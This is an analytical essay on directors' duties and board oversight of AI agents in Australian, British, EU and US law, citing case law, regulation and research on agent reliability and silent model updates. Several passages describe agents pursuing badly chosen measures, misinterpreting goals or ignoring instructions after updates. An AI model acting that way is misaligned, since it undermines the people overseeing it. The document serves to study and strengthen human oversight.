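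Lee nevertheless criticised the board severely. He read the minutes with "a sense of disquiet" because they showed little sustained questioning of management about obvious risks. He had to rely heavily on the minutes because none of the non-executives gave evidence at trial. His ruling suggests that a board can do its job poorly without breaching section 180. But ASIC lost partly because of how it framed its claims, which included a demand to end the junket business. A future case might succeed if it proposed a more modest step, such as requesting a quarterly report on an AI agent's errors.

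### AI summaries of board papers

Star's directors said nobody could reasonably expect them to read every page of board packs that ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived just before a meeting. Lee rejected this, reasoning that a board controls the information it receives, so directors should tell management to shorten packs that are too long.

He then considered directors who use AI to summarise their papers, although nobody had alleged this at Star. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, report that he saw principled and open use of the technology as a partial answer to information overload. He wanted boards to adopt formal policies on it and warned against directors privately relying on summaries without agreed rules. He wrote that the "use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and directors must still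 read the papers.

These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, so later courts need not follow them, but they are sensible. A program that summarised the December 2017 pack might have left out the background check, or might have found it when a tired director would have missed it. Either way, the director would remain personally responsible for understanding the papers.

### Delegating to an agent under Australian law

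Lee's rules on reliance assume that directors rely on people. Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to an AI system, because section 198D of the Corporations Act lets them delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI system is not a person in law.

An insurer's board would probably reply that it had delegated claims handling to the head of claims, who chose to use an agent. Under section 190, directors are responsible for what a delegate does as if they had done it themselves, unless they reasonably believed, after making any inquiries the circumstances called for, that the delegate would act properly and was reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether the head of claims must be competent in using AI as well as in handling claims, and whether the arrangement is in effect a delegation to AI if the manager simply hands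 everything to an agent.

Section 189 presumes that a director's reliance on an employee or expert was reasonable if the director acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. Bell doubts that this reliably protects a director who depends on an AI system's output, especially if nobody can explain how the system reached it. His lecture shows how an experienced judge reads the sections, though it is not a judgment. Directors would be safer relying on a manager who can explain how the company tested the agent than on one who can only pass on the agent's results.

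### Britain's statutory duties

The Companies Act 2006 sets out directors' general duties, and sections 172 to 174 are the most relevant to oversight. Section 172 requires a director to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success. Judges look mainly at what the director actually believed, so they rarely find that an honest but inattentive director breached it. Section 173 requires independent judgment. A director who approved whatever an AI system recommended would risk breaching it, as would one who followed a dominant colleague. Bell draws this comparison from an English case in which directors let a fellow director "bamboozle" them, and he observes that confident AI output can have the same effect.

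Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Every director must show the knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone in that role, and a director who has more must use it. A former software engineer on an insurer's board may therefore need to notice a weakness in an agent's testing that a retired banker could miss without breaching the duty.

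British directors face fewer lawsuits than these duties might suggest. Normally only the company can sue them, and a shareholder who wants to sue on its behalf needs the court's permission. Courts can also excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably. Many of the leading cases on supervision have come from government attempts to disqualify directors after a company failed.

### Supervising a delegate

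The best known of these followed the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost £827 million in unauthorised trades. He ran both the trading desk and the office that recorded and settled its trades, so he could hide his losses. An internal audit in 1994 had recommended separating the two jobs, but he kept both.

In Re Barings (No 5), Justice Jonathan Parker disqualified three former directors who had failed to supervise the company's business properly. He held that directors have a continuing duty to know and understand enough about the business to do their job. They may delegate work and, to a reasonable extent, trust the competence and integrity of the people below them, but they must still supervise. How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including their own role. The Court of Appeal had taken a similar position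 in Re Westmid Packing Services (1998), accepting that directors may divide up their work but not give up all responsibility for it.

Both courts were considering human delegates. Directors can reasonably trust a manager partly because the manager has professional training, owes legal duties, could lose their job or reputation, and can warn the directors that something is wrong. An AI agent has none of these legal duties or personal incentives, and "integrity" has no clear meaning for it. An agent also works much faster than an employee, so a mistake a clerk might make ten times in a morning could affect thousands of customers.

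Directors' duty to supervise therefore applies to software more readily than their permission to trust the people they delegate to. No English court appears to have treated an AI agent as a delegate, and courts may not need to, because the directors delegate to a manager who uses the agent, and they must supervise that manager. Section 174 and the duty to understand the business would still apply if the company had put no manager in charge. But directors would have to base their trust in the agent on things such as test results, limits on its permissions and checks by people who do not run it, rather than on its character.

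The facts of Barings also suggest that directors look for AI agents that assess their own work. If a claims agent decides claims and also produces the figures on how well it decided them, the company has repeated Leeson's combination of trading and record-keeping. This can cause trouble even if the agent is not dishonest, because an agent that misreads a policy when deciding a claim may misread it again when checking the result.

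### Personal accountability in British finance

Financial regulators can hold individuals to account under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, without relying on the Companies Act. The regime began with banks in 2016 and later covered most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule in an area that a senior manager runs, a regulator can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Chief executives and board chairs count as senior managers, but many ordinary non-executive directors do not.

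In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform built on conventional software, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately supervised the platform's supplier. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without testing them enough.

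A senior manager who accepted a vendor's word that a claims agent was reliable could face much the same criticism. The regime also makes it less likely that an AI system will have no clear owner, because the firm must record in advance which executive is responsible for each main part of the business. Australia has a comparable system, the Financial Accountability Regime, and ASIC suggests that firms consider AI when they assign responsibilities under it.

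### The European Union's AI Act

Each EU member state has its own company law, and some are strict. In Germany, members of a company's management board must show the care of a diligent and conscientious manager, and in a dispute they have to prove that they did. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance director of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because the company had lacked an adequate system for preventing bribery.

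EU legislation adds duties for particular technologies and industries. The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops or commissions it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it professionally. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Suppose a retailer buys an agent that screens job applications. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, reject or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

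Article 26 sets out what the retailer must do as the deployer:

- Use the agent according to the provider's instructions.
- Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the retailer controls it.
- Monitor the agent and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, informing the provider and the authorities.
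- Keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Tell employees and applicants that it is using the agent.

The retailer still has its own duties, whatever the provider has done. A stop button that satisfies Article 14 is of little use if the retailer gives nobody the authority to press it. Article 26 places these duties on the company and does not say what its directors must do. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Any claim against its directors would normally come under national company law.

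The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. Unlike the AI Act, it assigns duties to a company's management body, which Article 5 makes ultimately responsible for technology risk. The management body must approve the strategy for dealing with this risk, decide how much of it the company will tolerate, and fund and oversee the work. Its members must also keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

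DORA specifies some of the information directors need. They must set up channels that inform them about major incidents, the company's arrangements with technology suppliers, relevant planned changes and how those changes might affect important functions. The company must review its risk framework at least once a year and after a major incident. Larger companies must also reassess the risk after each major change to their systems or the processes that depend on them. These requirements go beyond a static oversight framework, but reassessment after a change still depends on someone recognising that the change is major.

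The legislators were thinking mainly of outages, cyber attacks and failing suppliers. DORA applies less clearly to an agent that runs without interruption but makes bad decisions. Its definition of technology risk is broad enough to include harm to a company's services, but an event counts as an incident only if it compromises system security. A supervisor could therefore find that a company managed an agent poorly without finding that it had failed to report an incident.

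### A month of wrongly rejected claims

Suppose an insurer's agent decides claims on home insurance policies. The vendor updates the model, and for a month the agent rejects valid claims for storm damage. The directors approved a budget for "claims automation" two years earlier, but they have not asked any questions since or received any reports on the agent. The insurer discovers the error only when customers complain.

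In Delaware, the directors would probably escape liability unless a shareholder could show that they had knowingly left a central legal risk unmonitored.

In Australia, the insurer itself would be in legal difficulty, because handling claims is a licensed financial service that it must provide efficiently, honestly and fairly. Its directors could cite Bekier and say that management had told them nothing to arouse suspicion. But Star's directors had an independent report and a regulator's review to reassure them, whereas this board had neither and had asked no questions. ASIC could argue that a reasonable insurance director would have arranged to receive basic figures on rejected claims and complaints long before the update. That argument has a fair chance of succeeding, though a judge might doubt that even a careful board would have caught the error within a month. If the head of claims saw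 complaints rising and did not tell the board, that executive would face greater legal risk than the directors.

A British court would probably reach a similar view under section 174 and Re Barings, because the directors knew they had automated a large part of the business and made no effort to understand or supervise it. It would be harder to find someone to sue them while the insurer remained solvent and they still ran it. Regulators would more likely begin by asking what the senior manager responsible for claims did to check the vendor's update before it went live.

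In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties might not apply even after December 2027, because the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of home insurance claims. National company law would govern any claim for damages, and in Germany the management board would have to prove that it had been careful. DORA would create a more immediate problem, because the directors should have had a channel for learning about the vendor and about planned changes that could affect claims handling. The model update was arguably such a change, but a supervisor could criticise the directors for lacking that channel even if the update had worked perfectly.

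## The case that existing duties and risk frameworks are enough

Most of the law that would apply to the insurer's claims agent in the previous section predates AI agents. Whatever technology a company uses, its directors must take reasonable care, or at least supervise in good faith. Many company lawyers and directors' bodies conclude that boards need no new duties for agents and should include agents in their existing risk, cyber security and audit systems.

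WilmerHale lawyers write in a Mondaq article about UK companies that AI "does not create new duties or alter existing ones", although it changes the context in which directors carry them out. The AICD also treats overseeing AI as part of directors' existing duties. In America, Akin advises boards without clear rules on AI to "fall back on the fundamental principles of corporate governance".

Courts can apply a broad duty to new technology without waiting for Parliament. A judge who asks what a reasonable director would have done in 2026 can consider what directors knew about agents by then, and can expect more of directors in 2030. A detailed statute written in early 2023 might have regulated chatbots closely and missed software that makes payments. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) similarly argued that prescriptive consumer rules may be clear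 for a while but can leave gaps as markets change, and that Australia's broad principles had largely avoided such gaps.

Supporters apply the same reasoning to risk frameworks. The AICD expects many organisations to manage AI risks through their existing frameworks and controls, and thinks some will not need a dedicated AI body. The manufacturer's finance team could set payment limits for the invoice agent as it would for a new clerk, the cyber security team could control the agent's accounts, and internal auditors could test a sample of its payments. The AICD's common controls for agents are also familiar: a documented risk appetite for the tasks an agent may perform, limits on what it can read or change, and logs that auditors can check.

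A separate system for AI can duplicate work. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company and one of the AICD's case studies, had a Risk Council for Data and AI that overlapped with existing functions and raised doubts about whether it could cope as AI use grew. Telstra redesigned it as an AI Risk Oversight Council, which considers only risks specific to AI and leaves privacy and cyber security to existing controls. The change supports using existing systems for most of the work, but Telstra evidently still thought some AI risks needed their own council.

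### A company answers for its software

If an agent chooses its own steps, a company might try to deny responsibility for what it does, and Air Canada tried something similar with a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

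Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and considered the chatbot simply part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

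According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he relied on it and that he lost money as a result. None of these elements depends on whether a person or a program wrote the statement. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development, because earlier cases had concerned automated tools that people had programmed in advance. This fits the supporters' argument, since the tribunal only had to extend an old rule slightly.

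*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot only gave information and could not issue a refund, so the case did not involve an agent acting through other systems. Air Canada lost because it had been careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have defended the same claim successfully.

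A business can break Australian consumer law by making a misleading statement even if it acted honestly and reasonably. In 2022 a court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay penalties after its algorithm produced results that misled consumers. Some respondents to the Australian Treasury's review worried that the rule would deter small businesses from using AI, which can generate false statements. The Treasury saw no reason to re-examine the rule. It gave the example of a small business that pays A$1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot. The business would be liable if the chatbot misled customers, but it could seek a remedy from the supplier if the fault made the chatbot unfit for its purpose.

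Claims that depend on a company's knowledge or intention are harder to establish. Australian courts can look at what its directors, employees and agents knew, but "agents" here means people or companies authorised to act for it, not software. Suppose an AI sales agent tells customers a product is in stock when warehouse records show it is not, and no employee notices. A customer could still claim for misleading conduct, but a claim that required dishonesty would fail unless a person had been dishonest.

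Some respondents raised this problem with the Treasury. The review reported that it had received no evidence that the existing rules for attributing liability to companies were unsuitable for AI, but added that agentic AI might require further consideration. That is weaker than a finding that the rules have no gaps. Even complete liability rules would determine only who pays after an agent causes harm, which gives a board a strong reason to supervise the agent without specifying how.

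### Banks keep checking their models

Supporters can also argue that existing frameworks already allow for change. Banks have long used statistical models, for example to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and they know that a model can become less accurate even if nobody changes its code. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on this "model risk" that called for an inventory of models, validation by people independent of the developers, ongoing monitoring, a review of each model at least once a year, and new validation after material changes.

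On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main practices but describes them more flexibly:

- Banks commonly keep an inventory with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all their models together.
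- They generally validate a model before its first use, by examining its design and comparing its output with real outcomes. The timing of later validation depends partly on how often the model changes and by how much.
- They monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, and adjust or rebuild it if necessary.
- They have experts challenge it who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get it changed.
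- They apply the same principles to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, but 6% do after interest rates rise. A bank that follows the guidance would notice the gap and investigate, even though nobody had requested a change to the model. Supporters can fairly say that this bank already has the staff and habits it needs to watch an agent whose behaviour shifts.

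However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", and its definition of a model also leaves out ordinary rule-based software. In the earlier example of the bank that uses an agent to review possible money laundering, the guidance would cover a statistical model that scores each transaction for risk, but not the agent that reads the score and closes the case. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a 2021 statement about models used in money-laundering compliance. The new guidance is not binding, and failure to follow it does not in itself expose a bank to supervisory criticism.

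Supporters would answer that agents remain subject to regulators' other expectations of banks. The footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for systems the guidance omits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also reads it to mean that banks' general obligations still apply to these tools. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the agencies had left bankers to work out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves.

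Regulators' approach has since given this view some support. In June 2026 unnamed sources told Reuters that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including the one for model risk, instead of writing rules for AI (CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October supervisors were reportedly asking banks how they limited agents' actions, whether they could audit agents' decisions and how they would shut agents down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

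In November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC tells examiners not to put this technology in its own risk category, and that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. This comes close to officially endorsing the view that existing duties and risk frameworks are enough. The OCC goes further than the AICD, which thinks boards should work with management to set a risk appetite for AI.

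The OCC still thought its examiners needed more than the existing material. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework has 16 components and imposes no new requirements. It covers matters such as whether a bank could reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, suspend the system and reverse any harm. The FDIC has also asked whether to reform its technology examinations, in a request that mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The regulators seem confident that existing principles apply to agents but less sure that their current procedures cover the details.

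### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Securities firms have years of experience with software that acts too quickly for a person to approve each step. Their worst failures show what happens when the controls are missing. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million.

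Knight had updated its router to take part in a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which started that day. The update reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so when the market opened, the setting activated Power Peg on that server. The server kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares.

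The router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. This left Knight with billions of dollars in positions it did not want. Investors rescued the company within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, fined Knight $12 million. The SEC identified several missing controls. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the company had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop the orders. Staff also had no adequate instructions for such an emergency. They removed the new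 code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's system must reject it if its price or size is outside set limits or if it appears to be a duplicate. The system must also block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a total credit or capital threshold. For example, if a customer has used $9.8 million of a $10 million threshold, the system should block a $300,000 order.

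The broker must keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. It must regularly review whether they work, fix any problems promptly, and review its market access business at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has done the review.

This arrangement gives supporters a good reply to the objection that directors meet too rarely to oversee fast software. The chief executive isn't expected to watch each order, because automatic limits work as fast as the trading system and managers review those limits at a human pace. A board could ask for the same division of work with an agent. An annual review would then be less dangerous, because a control would be operating between reviews.

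Knight's failure also shows that a sound rule achieves little if a company does not follow it. The rule had been in force for about a year, and the SEC found that Knight's certification for 2012 did not state that its controls complied. A threshold connected to the router would probably have stopped the trading much earlier. Supporters can therefore blame the way Knight applied its framework more than the framework itself, but a board has to guard against both flawed frameworks and poor application.

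### Agents' actions are harder to measure than trades

A share order has a fixed format that includes the stock, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and often a price, so a program can estimate the exposure before the order is sent. An invoice payment by the manufacturer's agent is similar, because the payment system can check the amount, the supplier and the day's total. The comparison also works well for refunds and purchases.

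It works badly for much of what agents do. If the invoice agent emails a supplier to accept 90 units as a complete delivery, it may give up the manufacturer's claim to the other ten, and no field in the email shows what that costs. When the insurer's agent rejects a claim for storm damage, the payment is zero, so a spending limit would not stop the rejection. The harm depends on what the policy covers and what caused the damage, which the company cannot check without assessing the claim again.

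The market access rule catches a series of modest orders because their values add up to a total that can be compared with a threshold. An AI agent reviewing money-laundering cases could wrongly close a thousand of them, each one unremarkable, and the bank would have no comparable total to check. It could limit the number of closures per day, but a high count might reflect a heavy caseload rather than wrong closures.

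Trading controls are also easier to apply because every order has to pass through the broker's systems on its way to the exchange. An agent with a browser and an email account can affect many systems, and a company may not have a single place to check everything the agent does.

A company can make the comparison fit better by limiting the actions an agent can take. It might give a customer service agent a refund tool that accepts only a customer number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, and cap each refund and the daily total. A refund then resembles a share order. But the company loses some of the flexibility that made it want an agent, and this approach does little for agents that mainly write, judge or negotiate.

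### What supporters concede

The organisations that hold this position acknowledge the difficulties. The AICD's guide says that AI risks often develop faster than traditional governance frameworks can address. It also warns that an agent may misinterpret its goal or pursue it in unintended ways, and that when an agent runs continuously, errors may go undetected for longer and compound. The WilmerHale lawyers accept that agents' autonomy can limit human oversight and allow errors to multiply before anyone notices. They recommend that boards receive figures on error rates, changes in a model's performance and cases passed to people, which many boards do not yet get.

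Akin concedes that existing law gives directors no clear minimum standard for judging whether their oversight of AI is adequate. By contrast, listed companies' audit committees must have charters and independent members, so directors can at least check whether they have met the basic requirements.

In Governance Intelligence's *Boards grapple with AI as governance team struggle to define oversight* (2025), Sebastian Weir of IBM Consulting says companies should reinforce their existing accountability frameworks, since regulators will not excuse a board on the grounds that an agent informed its decision. He concedes, however, that current governance models "may not be fully equipped" for autonomous agents because they focus on human decision-makers.

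These concessions weaken the claim about frameworks much more than the claim about duties. A duty of reasonable care can apply to any technology, but an annual review can miss changes in an agent's behaviour between reviews. If directors learn of such changes, the same duty may require them to change the review. A board could not defend an inadequate framework by saying that directors' duties already cover AI.

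## The case that frameworks for fixed software fail for agents

Even organisations that favour existing frameworks accept that an annual review can miss changes in an agent's behaviour. The Governance Institute of Australia, a membership body for governance and risk professionals, went further in May 2026, arguing that traditional frameworks generally suit systems that are "stable, predictable, and bounded in scope". It thinks agents expose structural limits in these frameworks, because policies and committee reviews may not establish how much authority an agent has or who is accountable for its actions.

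In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, a World Economic Forum article from April 2026, Sharma argues that there is a different mismatch, in which boards are handing decisions to agents while keeping governance designed for human judgement. In his view, an agent is less likely to break down than to pursue a badly chosen measure very competently, and an audit after the event comes too late.

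SEEK, an online employment marketplace, links these arguments in a case study for the Governance Institute of Australia. A company that sees an agent as a tool will rely on testing, version control and access management, while one that sees it as a delegate will also limit its authority, supervise it and decide when it must refer a matter to a person. SEEK believes most AI governance frameworks follow the tool model and assume that someone reviews the output before anything important happens.

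Neither publication measures how often older frameworks fail. Their case depends on specific ways an agent can cause harm that a static oversight framework would miss. Researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

### The approved system changes

Change control assumes that a company knows about a change before it takes effect. But an outside vendor may change an agent by releasing a new model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that such a release is not a change event inside the customer's organisation, so traditional change control would not catch it.

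Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent passes its tests in January. In March the vendor updates the model. In April the finance team gives the agent access to supplier records so it can correct addresses, and those records also contain bank details. In May a large supplier adopts a new invoice format. The agent now runs on a different model, can take more actions and reads different documents than when management approved it, even though nobody has rewritten it.

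The April change could matter more than it appears to, because permissions can combine. An agent that reads email, edits bank details and makes payments could act on a fraudulent email and pay a criminal, which it could not do with any one of those permissions alone. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, gives a similar example of a travel-booking agent that may also have the technical access to approve expenses or reassign budgets if nobody has explicitly ruled that out.

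Some changes cause visible errors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an agent that manages a code repository on the hosting platform GitHub and starts to fail when GitHub changes the format of its responses. Other changes are harder to notice. In *AI Assurance* (2026), a hypothetical travel assistant is told to recommend non-stop flights first, but occasionally ignores this instruction after a quiet model update. The software reports no error, and the company takes weeks to find the pattern.

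Companies can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider redirects to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers and found that five documented a way to do this. Only two published a central list showing the current dated version behind each general name. DeepSeek, for example, had used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024.

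None of the nine providers published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model a customer receives is the one the provider evaluated. Providers can also change the safety filters, hidden instructions or routing around a model without changing the model. The study covered only public documents and standard access, and a large customer might negotiate better notice of changes in its contract.

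Even a fixed version of a model may not be stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o evaluated the work of agents that adapted to its preferences. The researchers ran the same procedure on the same dated version eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect they were studying was strong in May and absent from every run in June. They considered an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but they could not inspect the model, and this is a single case.

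A provider can also change an agent's behaviour by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another inserted stray characters into the output. Customers' software still connected to the same service in the same way.

In a small test, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models. Database and login functions remained stable across models, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one of them the next, which might reflect a hidden change or the model's normal randomness. There is fairly strong evidence that hosted models change without notice, but much less on how often such changes harm a company's agents.

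### Tests cover a small share of what an agent might do

Someone testing the bank's interest program can read its rules to find where the calculation changes, then choose cases on either side of each change. One test can stand for thousands of loans that the program treats the same way. Chishti and colleagues observe that testers have no comparable method for language models, because the inputs are ordinary language and many expectations are implicit. They had to choose test cases by guessing what might go wrong.

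The number of possible sequences also grows quickly. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps can follow 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different sequences, before counting what it might write in each email. Testers can ignore most of these because they are harmless or very unlikely, but they still have to guess which ones matter. The Governance Institute of Australia warns that each additional tool or information source increases the number of unusual combinations.

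A passed test is also weaker evidence when an agent can get different results on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful measurements of this. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the researchers turned down the setting that adds randomness wherever the provider allowed it.

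They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds or fails on all five attempts scores 1. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could complete a task often failed it on other attempts.

A demonstration is a poor guide to an agent's performance. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A manager who sees only the best attempt will overestimate how reliable the agent is.

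Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but in varying orders. That is often harmless, but an invoice agent could use the same tools every time and still sometimes pay before checking the delivery record. Many models also performed differently when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. A test with one wording may therefore reveal little about how an agent will handle a customer's request that is worded differently.

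Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the research tasks. However, some results favour existing methods. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, and recent leading models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their success rate more closely.

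Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks and only one software design for each, so a company's own agent could perform better or worse. A model that almost always succeeded would also score highly for consistency, so greater capability could eventually solve much of this problem, though it had not by mid-2026. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated tests, with minimum results set in advance.

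### Small errors accumulate over long tasks

A company may approve an agent because it performs each step of its job well. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

The same formula can support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges it to show that a task can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the chance of success falls to s, where p is the chance of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and about 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in the reliability of each step therefore allows much longer tasks.

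The formula assumes that one error does not change the chance of another and that the agent never corrects its errors. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with numerical values and asking them to keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this test fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

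The researchers then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made. "Thinking" models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, largely avoided this effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps in one turn. The experiment shows that one error can raise the chance of another, but it tested 2025 models on simple addition, so it does not give an error rate for a current business agent.

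Recovery matters at least as much. An agent might notice that a payment total looks wrong and recalculate it, or another control might stop the payment. If the agent or a control corrects a share r of errors before they affect later steps, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r):

| Share of errors corrected in time | All 50 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
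| 24% | 68% | 47% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a healthcare system in which the lower levels of a hierarchy of checking agents absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors. The 80% figure is only an illustration. Recovery from an error also depends on the action, since an agent can recalculate a total but cannot always get a payment back.

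The survey treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, because real failures often cluster. In Vending-Bench, a test the survey discusses, agents run a long-running simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. Researchers could not explain these failures by the amount of accumulated text alone.

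An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are clustered. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors across 100 runs of 100 steps each. If the errors are independent, about 63 runs contain at least one. If all the errors fall in five runs, with 20 in each, the other 95 runs are perfect. A report would show 99% accuracy per step in both cases, but in the second the company has a few very serious failures to find. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole course of a task.

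### Harm can build up between reports

Periodic review works only if little serious harm can occur between reports. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day, 10 of them faulty, will take 900 faulty actions in a 90-day quarter. Its error rate is only 0.5%, which a report might present as within target.

The delay before directors learn of a fault can exceed a quarter. If data collection for the board papers ends 14 days before each quarterly meeting, a fault that starts just after the cut-off will miss that meeting's papers. The directors will first see it at the following meeting, about 104 days after it began. At ten faulty actions a day, the agent will have taken about 1,040 by then. If the board reviewed the agent only once a year, the total could reach 3,650.

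More frequent board meetings would help only a little. At the S&P 500 average of 7.1 meetings a year, an agent with a fault could still take about 510 faulty actions between meetings. If a manager or an automatic alert detected the fault within a day and stopped the agent, there would be about 10. The total depends mainly on how quickly someone can notice the fault and stop the agent.

Conventional software can also cause harm faster than people report it, as it did at Knight Capital in 45 minutes. But some agents are harder to supervise because their mistakes may look like ordinary work. Knight's unwanted trades quickly created enormous positions, whereas an AI agent that wrongly rejects 10 insurance claims a day produces 10 letters that resemble correct rejections. Evans and colleagues add that agents can make chains of decisions faster than people can review them.

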